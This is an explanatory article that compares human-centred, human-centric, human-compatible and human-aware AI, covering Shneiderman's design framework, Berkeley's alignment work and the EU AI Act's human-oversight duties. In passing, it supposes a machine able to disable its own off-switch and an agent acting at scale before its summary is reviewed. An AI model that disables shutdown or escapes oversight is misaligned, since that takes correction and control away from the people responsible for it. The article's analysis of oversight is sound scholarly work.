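# Human-centred, human-compatible and human-aware AI: what the labels mean and how they differ

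## What the labels share and the questions that separate them

Human-centred, human-centric, human-compatible and human-aware AI are names for the kind of artificial intelligence that their proponents want built. Researchers, companies and governments have adopted them since about 2016. Most uses of the labels reflect the same complaint, that AI developers have attended to what machines can do and neglected the people around the machines. The proposed remedies have much less in common. Some concern software design and some concern the law, while others would change what a machine pursues or what it can infer about the people it deals with.

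Human-centred AI is AI designed around the needs, abilities and control of the people who use it or whom it affects. For example, the University of Maryland computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks for technologies that "augment, amplify, empower, and enhance humans rather than replace them". Human-centric AI, the form common in law and policy, means that AI must serve people and respect their dignity and rights. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the term in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Human-compatible AI is the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's term for machines that pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Human-aware AI is AI that models the goals, beliefs and expectations of the people it works with and acts on those models. Subbarao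 Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued for it in his 2018 presidential address to the main American association of AI researchers. The published version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), calls for systems capable of "effectively interacting, collaborating and teaming with humans".

### Objective, alignment, interaction, augmentation

An AI system's objective is the result its designers have set it to achieve, usually written as a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as minutes of travel for a route planner. In the textbook version, the designer supplies a function that gives every outcome a number, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected number. Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), bases its account of the whole field on this idea. Its *About* page explains intelligent behaviour as behaviour "likely to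 be successful in achieving objectives". On that account, a very intelligent machine can still do harm, because it ignores whatever the designers left out of the objective. For example, a route planner that minimises only travel time will send lorries past a school if that route is a minute faster.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people in general intend. Those groups can want different things. The owners of a video service may want people to watch for hours, while a viewer may want to get to bed on time, so calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. Another question is how the system acquires the intended values. In 2016 Russell said that leaving designers to specify the values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should learn them by observing people. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating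 How To Design Robots That Can Learn*, which reported the remark, then raises the difficulty that people do not all share the same values.

Human-computer interaction is the academic study of how people use computers and how to design computers they can use well. The field is older than any of the four labels in their present use. Carnegie Mellon University founded its Human-Computer Interaction Institute in 1993, and the site of the Studio for Creative Inquiry describes the institute's subject as technology that "harmonizes with and improves human capabilities, goals, and social environments". The institute's staff come from design and the behavioural and social sciences as well as computer science. Much of the field's method is called human-centred design, in which designers find out what users need, build a prototype, watch people use it and revise it. Alignment researchers study what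 objective a machine pursues, while researchers in human-computer interaction are more likely to study what a person can get done with it.

Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person can do, and replacement means using it to do the task in the person's place. Software that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray for a radiologist to examine augments the radiologist, while software that issues the report without a radiologist replaces one. The same tool can do both, for example if marking X-rays lets one radiologist read as many as two did before and the second is let go.

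Kambhampati thinks that AI has swung between the two aims since it began. He observes that its famous successes came either far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in competition with them, as with the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. Most writers on human-centred AI favour augmentation. In *Defining Human-Centered AI*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023) reviewed 109 papers and found that augmentation and human control were the most notable recurring ideas in the definitions. Not every definition includes them, however. The one by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, which the review reproduces, requires designers to treat a system as part of a larger one that includes users, operators, clients and people nearby. As worded, it could cover a fully automatic system.

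### One list, two research programmes

These loose definitions make it easy to group unlike things together. In *We're only human after all*, a critique of human-centred AI, Ryan (2024) counts at least 27 universities with labs, institutes or centres that promote the approach. His examples include the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The similar names encourage this grouping, and Ryan was not the first to read the Berkeley centre this way. In the week it launched, Popular Science said the centre would look for ways to make AI "more user-friendly".

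The terms of the centre's founding grant suggest something else. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years, from the foundation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, to help establish AI safety as a research field. The research topics it lists include:

- inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from behaviour the objective that the behaviour serves, with text and video among the sources;
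- objectives that contain only partly defined terms, such as "health" and "death";
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of calculation;
- trade-offs among people, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

Interfaces, workplaces and studies of users do not appear among them. At the centre's launch, Russell said he wanted "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions", according to TerraSwarm (2016), the blog of another research project. Seven years later, Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) still described the centre as a hub "focused on technical AI safety". Shneiderman, by contrast, recommends sound software engineering, a safety culture among managers, and independent oversight of the kind that auditors and insurers provide.

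Both programmes aim to keep people in control, which makes Ryan's list an understandable simplification. CHAI (2022) gives its aim as systems over which humans "can retain control" even when the systems match or exceed human decision-making, and Shneiderman wants a high level of human control together with a high level of automation. Shneiderman would build that control around the machine, in what the operator can see, predict and override, while CHAI would build it into the machine's objective. In a text that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the centre proposes AI systems that are uncertain of their objectives and defer to humans because of that uncertainty. A proof that such a machine will let a nurse switch it off is no evidence that the nurse can find the switch, and a well-placed switch would help little if the machine could disable it.

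Ryan's literature search shows how unsettled the boundary of human-centred AI is. His list of institutions includes the Berkeley centre, but he searched for publications using "human-centred", "human-centered" and "human-centric", so he would have missed a paper that used only the centre's own label, "human-compatible". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a survey of approaches, draws the boundary much wider. It counts both the alignment of AI with human values and the computational modelling of human thought as human-centred, which covers a good part of Russell's and Kambhampati's work. Such a broad usage is legitimate, but readers can then no longer tell from the label what kind of work is being done.

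### Four questions to put to each label

Since the names give so little away, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What does the label describe: an ability of a system, a process of design, a goal or a legal duty?
2. Which people does it mean: users, operators, those affected, citizens or humanity?
3. What part do they play: beneficiary, controller, thing modelled, standard of performance or partner?
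4. What would count as failing to deserve the label?

How to check a label depends on whether it describes an ability, a process or a goal. One can check an ability by running the system and a process by asking how the developers worked. A team might spend a year interviewing nurses and rightly end up with a simple form that has no model of the nurse, in which case the process was human-centred but the product is not human-aware. Goals are harder to check than abilities or processes, and people tend to start using the labels to describe goals. For example, ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to AI that puts human interests "at the forefront". *Philanthropies Back Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) connected the pledge with Shneiderman's programme for designers, although Russell could have endorsed the same goal just as easily.

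The word "human" can also refer to different people. In a bank that uses AI to screen loans, the clerk is the user and the applicant is the person affected, and a system that suits the clerk may do nothing for the applicant. Kambhampati writes mostly about the person who works alongside the machine. Riedl's definition extends to people in close proximity. The European expert group, in the passage that Schmager and colleagues quote, refers to "the service of humanity and the common good", but designers cannot test a prototype with all of humanity.

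Even within human-centred AI, there is disagreement over the part people play. One widely used definition, which Schmager and colleagues attribute to Wei Xu, includes technology that is "more like human intelligence", which makes people a standard for the machine to approach. Shneiderman considers imitating people a respectable aim for science but a mistake in designing tools, whose users may be better served by something comprehensible, predictable and controllable. The *About* page of Stanford HAI, the Stanford institute on Ryan's list, describes AI that both augments people and takes inspiration from human intelligence. A chatty, human-sounding assistant could count as progress under one definition of human-centred AI and as a warning sign under another. Kambhampati treats people both as the machine's partners and as something the machine must model to be a good partner.

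Most definitions handle the last question worst. About two thirds of the papers in the review by Schmager and colleagues did not define human-centred AI. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* defines it as an approach that "prioritizes human needs, values, and well-being" throughout development and deployment, but probably few developers would say they do otherwise. Kambhampati is more helpful because he describes a failure. Much early work on AI with a human in the loop, where a person supplies input or correction while the system runs, used people to make up for the machine's limitations. It required humans to be "AI-aware" when the AI should have been human-aware. Russell's demand for proofs is stricter. Taken literally, it disqualifies any system whose behaviour nobody has proved anything about, however well the system has behaved so far.

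### Centred and centric

"Human-centric" is more common in law and policy and "human-centred" in design research, but many authors use the two interchangeably. Schmager and colleagues include the European group's "human-centric" passage in their table of definitions of human-centred AI. They also point out that Virginia Dignum, a member of that group, co-wrote another definition in the same table that uses the spelling "human-centered". "Human-centric" also appears outside policy. In one study they review, researchers build on Shneiderman's work to design tools for exploring large datasets and call the result a human-centric framework. A reader therefore has to look at what a text asks for, and of whom, to decide which programme it belongs to.

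### When the labels took hold

Schmager and colleagues note that the phrase "human-centered artificial intelligence" appeared in the title of an encyclopedia article as early as 1999. The dates below mark when a conference, a funded centre, a public body or a leading researcher adopted one of the labels in its present sense.

- **2016:** The International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings, made human-aware AI its special theme. Kambhampati records the tagline: "why intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it?"
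- **August 2016:** Berkeley opened its centre under Russell, with the news dated 29 August in CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016).
- **March 2019:** Stanford launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI.
- **2019:** The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines, with "human-centric" as the preferred word.
- **2020:** Shneiderman published his framework for human-centred AI, which treats human control and computer automation as two separate scales.

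## Human-centred AI: a way of designing systems

Engineers called systems "human-centred" well before AI researchers took up the phrase. In Britain in the 1980s, they used it in an argument about lathes and design offices. That argument drew on, and partly rejected, an older American idea that people and computers should think together.

### Before AI adopted the word

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) reported how he had spent the hours he regarded as work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching for information, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot others. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours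 calculating comparable figures, which he then compared in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he proposed a division of labour that has lasted, in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

He contrasted this with some of the large control systems of his day, whose operators mainly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. He thought those operators were there more to help the system than to be helped by it. However, Licklider did not expect the partnership he preferred to be permanent. He conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future and guessed that 15 years of close partnership would come first, adding that the figure might be 10 or 500. He put the person's goals and judgement at the centre because of what computers then lacked,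 and he expected that reason to stop applying eventually.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, centred design on a larger unit, a trained person together with that person's tools, language and working methods. He imagined an architect laying out a building on a screen about three feet across, with a computer as "clerk". The computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do. Since the unit includes training and method, a faster computer may help very little if the architect keeps working in the old way. Engelbart wanted to begin with a system for computer programmers, so that the first gains would speed up the rest of the research.

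By the 1980s some British engineers feared that computers were taking skill away from people. Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, traced the danger to Taylorism, Frederick Winslow Taylor's management method, in which managers do the thinking and tell each worker exactly what to do. Cooley, an aerospace engineer and trade unionist, received the Right Livelihood Award for "human-centred, socially useful production" (Right Livelihood, *Mike Cooley*). He argued that a system is more robust when it uses human judgement, because people are good at handling uncertainty. He thought systems designers were wrong to see that judgement as a source of uncertainty and to leave as little room for it as possible.

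Cooley's main example was the lathe. On a numerically controlled lathe, a programmer describes the part in symbolic commands that define points, lines and surfaces, and the machine cuts accordingly, leaving the skilled turner little to do. Cooley described an alternative in which the turner uses a crank or joystick to move the tool on a display of the workpiece, and the system derives the tool motions from the turner's hand movements. The computer still guides the cut, but the turner's knowledge stays in use. Large companies showed no enthusiasm for the method, which Cooley attributed to politics. He may have been right, but he did not compare the two methods' costs or output, which would have mattered to factory owners.

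Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer whom Cooley quotes at length, saw the same choice in design offices. A firm could give designers better tools for using their skill, or it could break their work into a series of simple choices that someone with less training could make. Rosenbrock built a tool of the first kind, which displayed a control system's stability, speed of response and other properties. A designer who disliked the result could see from the display how to improve it.

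Cooley disagreed directly with Licklider about handing the routine part of design to a machine and leaving the creative part to a person. He argued that this repeated Taylor's separation of hand and brain, because designers reach a judgement by working through the routine material, and nobody can specify in advance when the creative step will come. Licklider's 1957 diary only partly supports this argument. Once Licklider had his graphs, the relations in them were obvious to him at once, so a machine could presumably have done the plotting without loss. It is less clear whether the same holds for a building or an aircraft wing. As evidence that the machine's pace could do harm, Cooley cited experiments in which an engineer's design efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second.

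In the United States, meanwhile, psychologists and computer scientists were asking why people found computers so hard to use. Donald Norman and Stephen Draper's collection *User Centered System Design* (1986) centred design on the user's goals and understanding. Norman wanted designers to narrow two gaps, one between what a user intends and what the controls allow, and the other between what the machine is doing and what the user can understand of it. The user in this work could be anyone at a computer, not specifically a worker at risk of losing a trade, as in Cooley's.

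The international standard ISO 9241-210, first published in 2010, formalised the human-centred design cycle. It uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system can affect people who never use it. Because the standard centres on a procedure, a manufacturer could interview every lathe operator in the factory, test each prototype with them and still produce a lathe that needs no operator.

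### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman began his 2020 paper with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It has ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. The Society of Automotive Engineers uses a similar scale for cars, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. On both scales, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman admits that he had repeated the idea in his own textbooks. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

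Shneiderman replaced the single line with two axes. Computer automation runs from low on the left to high on the right, and human control from low at the bottom to high at the top. The old scale becomes a diagonal from top left to bottom right, and a designer who believes in it has no reason to look at the top right corner, where both are high. He placed four designs for a hospital pain pump on the chart:

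- **Low automation, low control:** a drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals.
- **High automation, low control:** a machine selects the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, none of which measures how much pain the patient feels.
- **Low automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock prevents another for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours.
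- **High automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger, and software uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. The pump explains why it limits the drug, and a hospital control centre watches over hundreds of pumps.

He does not want every product in the top right corner. People who play the piano or ride a bicycle want to do it themselves, so those activities belong at the top left. Airbags and implanted defibrillators belong at the bottom right, because they must act before anyone could intervene. He also marks danger zones where there is too much automation or too much human control. His example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. His example of too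 much human control is a pilot who could engage reverse thrust in mid-air and might do so by mistake. Aircraft therefore have a lock that releases only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

To combine high human control with high automation, Shneiderman relies mostly on the design of the controls. The display should continuously show what the user is working on. Actions should be quick, small and reversible, and the machine should acknowledge each one, show its progress and report when it has finished. A phone camera does most of this. It sets the aperture and focus automatically and shows the picture before the owner takes it. If it focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the owner can touch the friend's face on the screen to refocus.

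Shneiderman thinks this chart ends a fifty-year dispute between researchers who wanted artificial intelligence and researchers who wanted to augment human intelligence. He criticised Google's design guidebook for still treating automation and augmentation as alternatives that designers must weigh against each other. If he is right, the conflict between augmenting people and replacing them often results from poor design.

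### Whether the axes are independent

Shneiderman must be using "human control" in two senses in the 2020 paper, because he classifies anti-lock brakes in two ways. He first lists them among devices with high automation and low human control, since no driver could react quickly enough to do the same job. Later he includes them among examples that combine high automation with high human control, because they help a driver keep traction on a bad road. Both descriptions are fair, since the driver loses control of the brake pressure but gains control of where the car goes.

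The old scale is right when a task consists of a fixed number of decisions and either the person or the computer makes each one. The person then makes whatever share the computer doesn't, so control falls by exactly as much as automation rises. A designer can avoid this trade-off by letting both act on the same decision, as when the camera picks a focus point and its owner picks another, or by creating decisions that nobody had before. Surgical robots, another of Shneiderman's examples, let a surgeon choose a more precise cut in a hard-to-reach organ than an unaided hand could make.

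A system can also score high on both automation and human control just because the two are measured differently. A phone camera makes many adjustments for each picture, while its owner makes three or four choices. It scores high on automation when decisions are simply counted, and also on human control when they are weighted by importance. That may be a sensible way to judge a camera, but the result then depends on who assigns the weights.

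Shneiderman's pain pump example shows why it matters who has control, and over what. In the simpler trigger design, the patient controls the dosing, the frequency and the total, within the limits of the lock. In the design he prefers, the patient asks for more and the software decides how much. The patient has therefore given up control over the size of the dose in return for automation, as the old scale predicts. Shneiderman could reply that patients care about relief without the risk of an overdose, that the more automated pump gives them more control over that, and that the hospital's control centre supplies human control too. But a chart with one axis for "human control" combines the patient's control with that of a nurse at a distant screen. His plans for cars have the same problem. He expects drivers to need less control over time as regional centres take on more supervision, yet his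 goal for 2040 still counts as high human control.

The best evidence that automation and human control are not independent is automation's effect on the person who is supposed to stay in control. An override is useful only to someone who notices that something is wrong, knows what to do and has time to do it. People who rarely need to act tend to stop watching and lose the skill. Shneiderman cites the classic paper on these "ironies of automation", published by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, and lists lost skills and fading vigilance among the difficult questions that remain. His discussion of Tesla's Autopilot illustrates the problem. The driver keeps the steering wheel and both pedals, and so nominally has full control, but the name Autopilot and the ease of ignoring warnings encourage the driver to pay less attention. The added automation then reduces human control.

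The two axes therefore measure different things, but a change in one often causes a change in the other. The size of that effect depends on how fast the task is, how much the person can see and whether mistakes can be undone. Shneiderman is right that more automation need not mean less control. The phone camera is enough to show this, but not the much stronger claim that good designers can provide plenty of both in a hospital or a car. He asks researchers to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a company can rate almost any product high on both by choosing which decisions to count.

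### Where the definitions conflict

Shneiderman's meaning of human-centred AI has changed. Schmager and colleagues report that in his papers the term was the name of the two-axis chart in 2020 and a general approach in 2021, one that combines AI algorithms with the methods of human-centred design. His own page from 2022 adds a preferred vocabulary, with "supertools" and "active appliances" as models for designers. He has consistently wanted AI that empowers people rather than imitating them.

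The other definitions that Schmager and colleagues report differ in emphasis. Wei Xu's, from 2019, has three parts: ethical design that does not replace people, technology that is more like human intelligence, and human-factors work to make products useful and understandable. Stanford's institute wants AI that augments people, serves the needs of society and draws inspiration from human beings. Mark Riedl (2019) says a system should be able to understand people, including the expectations of their culture, and explain itself to non-experts. For Virginia and Frank Dignum (2020), a system is human-centred if it shows awareness that it does its task for someone, at a particular place and time. They regard the way people develop and use a system as part of the system.

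Xu's 2019 wording conflicts with Shneiderman's position. A team that tries to make its software think more like a person is working towards Xu's goal, but in Shneiderman's view it has probably confused a scientific aim with a practical one. The conflict is fairly narrow, since Xu asked for the depth of human intelligence and did not mention a human voice or face. It faded with the revised version of 2022. As Schmager and colleagues describe that version, its technology part is about finding out what people need and testing prototypes with them, which Shneiderman could fully accept.

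Stanford differs mostly in emphasis. Drawing inspiration from people concerns where researchers get their ideas, and a program inspired by the brain can still have a plain interface. Schmager and colleagues also report that the institute wants AI to reflect the depth of human intelligence. Applying that goal to products would raise the same disagreement as Xu's earlier wording.

Riedl and Shneiderman both want people to understand the machine, but they disagree about whether it should also model its users. Riedl wants AI to have something like a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. A program with that ability might respond differently to two users who press the same button, because it has inferred different things about them. Shneiderman wants consistent interfaces whose behaviour users can predict. A designer can reduce the conflict by showing users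 what the program has inferred and letting them correct it, but some conflict remains because each adaptation gives users one more thing to predict.

Riedl's definition and the Dignums' differ only in emphasis, but the difference has practical effects. Both treat an AI system as one part of a social arrangement. Riedl focuses mainly on what the machine can understand and explain, while the Dignums look more at the arrangement. For example, two benefits offices might use identical software, but only one might let its clerks depart from the software's recommendations. An engineer testing the software for Riedl's two abilities would get the same results in both offices, but the Dignums have grounds to treat the offices as different systems. Neither definition conflicts with Xu's, which requires explainable products and leaves room for the social setting.

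*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) proposes a technical definition meant to turn broad ethical guidelines into something engineers can build. It describes a human-centred agent through its observations, actions, explanations, requirements and internal models. The agent's actions must be directly relevant to the people around it. A program that decides on someone's mortgage qualifies, while one that steers a satellite does not, even though television viewers might notice an error. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is hard to define formally, and one of their difficult cases is a robot that drains the household battery before dinner. The agent must also never be fully autonomous. People must always be able to intervene, so some of the agent's inputs must detect when a person wants it to stop.

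Shneiderman accepts full computer control when there is no time for anything else, as with the implanted defibrillator, which would be useless if it waited to see whether its owner objected. Serafini and colleagues could perhaps answer that they had in mind agents that collaborate with people, or that a doctor can switch the device off at a check-up. But switching it off weeks later is different from intervening before the shock. If their rule covers the moment of action, the two definitions conflict over this device.

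*Configurations of human-centered AI at work* (2023), a review from the Ruhr University Bochum, argues that many of the remaining differences come from the workplaces that authors have in mind. Psychologists tend to look for jobs that leave operators with authority and protect their well-being. Engineers in manufacturing often look for AI that makes up for a worker's weaknesses on the production line. The review treats these criteria as complementary, with different people in an organisation responsible for each. That is true in some workplaces, but the criteria can also conflict, as with Cooley's lathe. An engineer who sees the turner's variability as a weakness will compensate for it, which may leave the turner with little authority for a psychologist to protect later.

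### Six challenges from 26 experts

Specialists in human-centred AI have also tried to write down what they agree on. Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues (2023), in *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, report the work of 26 experts from North America, Europe and Asia, among them Shneiderman and Xu. The group started in early 2021 with an online questionnaire about what stood in the way of human-centred AI. Members sorted and ranked the answers, presented them at a conference on human-computer interaction that July, and reduced them to six in a closed meeting the next day. AI, they concluded, should:

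1. serve human well-being;
2. be responsible;
3. respect privacy;
4. follow human-centred methods of design and evaluation;
5. be subject to governance and independent oversight;
6. respect the way people think when they interact with it.

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues say that the six challenges are of different kinds. Well-being is the purpose, responsibility and privacy are principles, the fourth and fifth challenges are about process, and the last describes the product they hope for. The earlier definitions are hard to compare partly for the same reason, since ISO 9241-210 describes a process and Shneiderman's chart describes a product.

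The group agreed that AI should augment people and not replace them. Its members already favoured this approach, since they were volunteers whom the organisers found through professional networks. The group's list of six challenges also does not rank well-being above privacy or privacy above well-being, so it leaves open how to choose when the two conflict. For example, an app that listens to the conversations of older people living alone could detect depression, which might improve their well-being but considerably reduce their privacy.

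Unlike the 2020 chart, the paper accounts for change over time. A conventional program follows the rules its programmers gave it, but a learning system can change after release, and so can its users' values and circumstances. A pain pump that was in the top right corner of the chart when the hospital bought it might be somewhere else on it two years later. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues therefore want oversight to continue for as long as the system is in use.

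### Language models and agents

Human-centred design starts with the users and their tasks, but the developer of a general-purpose language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, does not know in advance who will use it or for what. One person uses it to draft a complaint and another to check a dosage. Employers may not know either. *Configurations of human-centered AI at work* observes that generative AI often enters a workplace because individual employees like it, without being officially introduced. In that case, nobody has studied the task, consulted the people affected or decided who should check the output.

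In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) tries to update the approach, covering generative AI along with robots, automated vehicles and decision systems. Xu says older machines, such as washing machines and elevators, follow fixed rules, wait for instructions and give the same output each time. AI systems, by contrast, can start actions themselves, and people cannot fully predict what they will do. Xu's examples of older machines are awkward for Shneiderman, whose positive examples in 2020 include the same two devices, along with thermostats and ovens. Much of the evidence that high automation and high control go together therefore comes from devices that Xu would not call AI. Unlike an elevator, a language model may respond differently when given the same instruction twice.

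Xu repeats Shneiderman's aim of enhancing human performance without replacing people, but changes the role of the machine. He argues that AI may become a collaborator as long as people keep the leading role and make the final decision. Shneiderman objects to describing computers as teammates at all. Xu accepts that the metaphor could lead to a loss of human control, so he insists on human authority. This shifts the emphasis from what a person can do while operating a system to who makes the final decision.

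Having the last word may not give a person enough control if the system does a lot of work before reporting back. An agent (a language model that can use other software) that is asked to reorganise a company's customer records may open, merge and delete thousands of entries first. The manager who approves the result has final authority but will probably read only the agent's own summary. Shneiderman's older rules require more than final approval. To work in small, reversible steps, the agent would have to keep the original records, and a continuous display would let the manager notice early that it was merging two customers who share a name. Neither rule helps much with an email that the agent has already sent. The stop signal of Serafini and colleagues also becomes harder to build if the agent has started other programs, because all of them have to stop as well.

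The 2026 survey of human-centred AI widens the definition in a different direction by counting value alignment as part of the field. This makes good sense for language models in particular, because developers settle much of a model's behaviour in training, before anyone designs the interface. A definition limited to the interface would leave out those earlier decisions.

The old dispute about imitation has returned as a disagreement about how AI should handle users' emotions. In 2020 Shneiderman questioned an IBM guideline that a system should "endear itself to the user" and form an emotional bond. Xu expects AI to recognise a user's emotional state and lists emotional interaction between people and AI as a research topic. Both think people should stay in charge, but they would probably give different advice to the designer of a chatbot that notices its user is lonely.

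Ozmen Garibay and 25 colleagues argued that people should stay in charge of AI systems partly because people are better at, among other things, logical reasoning, language processing and creativity. Their paper went online in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the claim about language soon looked doubtful. Licklider had recognised in 1960 that this kind of argument weakens as machines improve. Ozmen Garibay's group gave a second reason, that people, not the systems, are accountable for what AI does. This reason holds even where the machine is better at the task, but it requires the accountable person to understand the system well enough to anticipate problems.

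## Human-centric AI: a principle of law and policy

Officials who call for "human-centric" AI are usually writing about rights. They use the word to say whom AI must serve and what it may not do to people, and leave developers to work out how to build it. Most texts that use the word are not legally binding. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which uses it in its statement of purpose and sets out enforceable duties in later articles.

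### The expert group's definition

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and the group presented the final version in April 2019. Its definition of human-centric AI, which The IT Law Wiki's *Human-centric AI* reproduces, makes human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems by requiring respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU's Treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group traced all these rights to human dignity and said that human beings have "a unique and inalienable moral status". It also asked for consideration of nature, other living beings and future generations, but it gave only humans this special status, a ranking that some philosophers reject.

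A definition based on dignity also covers people who never use the system. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief by the think tank cep, individuals have fundamental rights under the guidelines because of their moral status as human beings. When a bank screens loan applications with AI, the applicant therefore has as strong a claim to these rights as the clerk who uses the system.

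Rights also restrict trade-offs. Suppose software for detecting benefit fraud saves a city millions, but most of the people it wrongly accuses are immigrants. A designer who adds up costs and benefits might accept that, but a lawyer applying the Charter would ask whether the software discriminates, and could count the savings only as part of an argument that the interference with their rights was proportionate. The Charter allows proportionate limits on many rights, but it declares dignity inviolable.

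None of this gives an engineer a procedure. The ISO standard for human-centred design does, but a team could follow it, treating recruiters as the users, and still build a recruitment tool that recruiters like but that ranks women below equally qualified men. That tool would violate the Charter even though the design process was human-centred. Conversely, someone could write a spam filter without consulting anybody and infringe no one's rights.

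The guidelines do include some principles for design. The division of tasks between people and AI should follow "human-centric design principles" and leave people a meaningful choice. The guidelines also set seven requirements, among them human agency and oversight. Oversight can mean that a person is able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether to use it at all. In July 2020 the expert group turned the requirements into a checklist, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page describes as a tool for self-assessment. A company that rates itself poorly faces no penalty. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose European policy manager sat on the expert group, supported the guidelines in *Laying down the law on AI* but considered a voluntary framework only a first step.

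The group also had a commercial aim. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" that would protect and benefit both individuals and the common good. The drafters expected this to earn users' trust, increase the use of AI and help Europe compete. Protecting people and selling more AI are compatible in many cases, and both aims later carried over into the AI Act.

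### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and, in the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It is also meant to ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation.

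Article 1 is meant to promote the use of human-centric AI, but it places no duty on developers. The Act does not define "human-centric", so a regulator cannot fine a company simply for selling AI that is not human-centric.

The recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, clarify the term "human-centric" a little. Recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes AI as "a tool for people" whose ultimate aim is to increase human well-being. Recital 7 adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the expert group's guidelines into account, so a lawyer can trace the undefined term back to the 2019 definition. The European Commission's *AI Act* page goes further and claims that the Act and related policies together "guarantee" human-centric AI.

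Any guarantee comes from the Act's specific duties. The Act prohibits some practices outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work or in schools. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess credit, it adds requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

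Human oversight is the power and duty of a person to monitor an AI system and to override or stop it. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people in charge to:

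- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not otherwise require a person to approve each decision.

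Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have operational limits that it cannot override. This resembles the demand by Serafini and colleagues that people always be able to intervene. The requirement for suitable interface tools is close to Shneiderman's advice about controls. It gives engineers some guidance on how to build the system, although it specifies what the overseer must be able to do and leaves the screen layout to the engineers.

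Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). In the bank example, the software company would have to make it possible to reverse a refusal, and the bank would have to employ someone who knows when to reverse one and is allowed to. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

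The applicant benefits only indirectly, through an overseer who works for the bank. That overseer has few obligations. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) examined the Commission's draft of the law from the standpoint of public services and found little in it about what overseers must do. Overseers can also become less vigilant as automation improves, so an arrangement that complies with the law may still provide poor oversight.

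### When the duties apply

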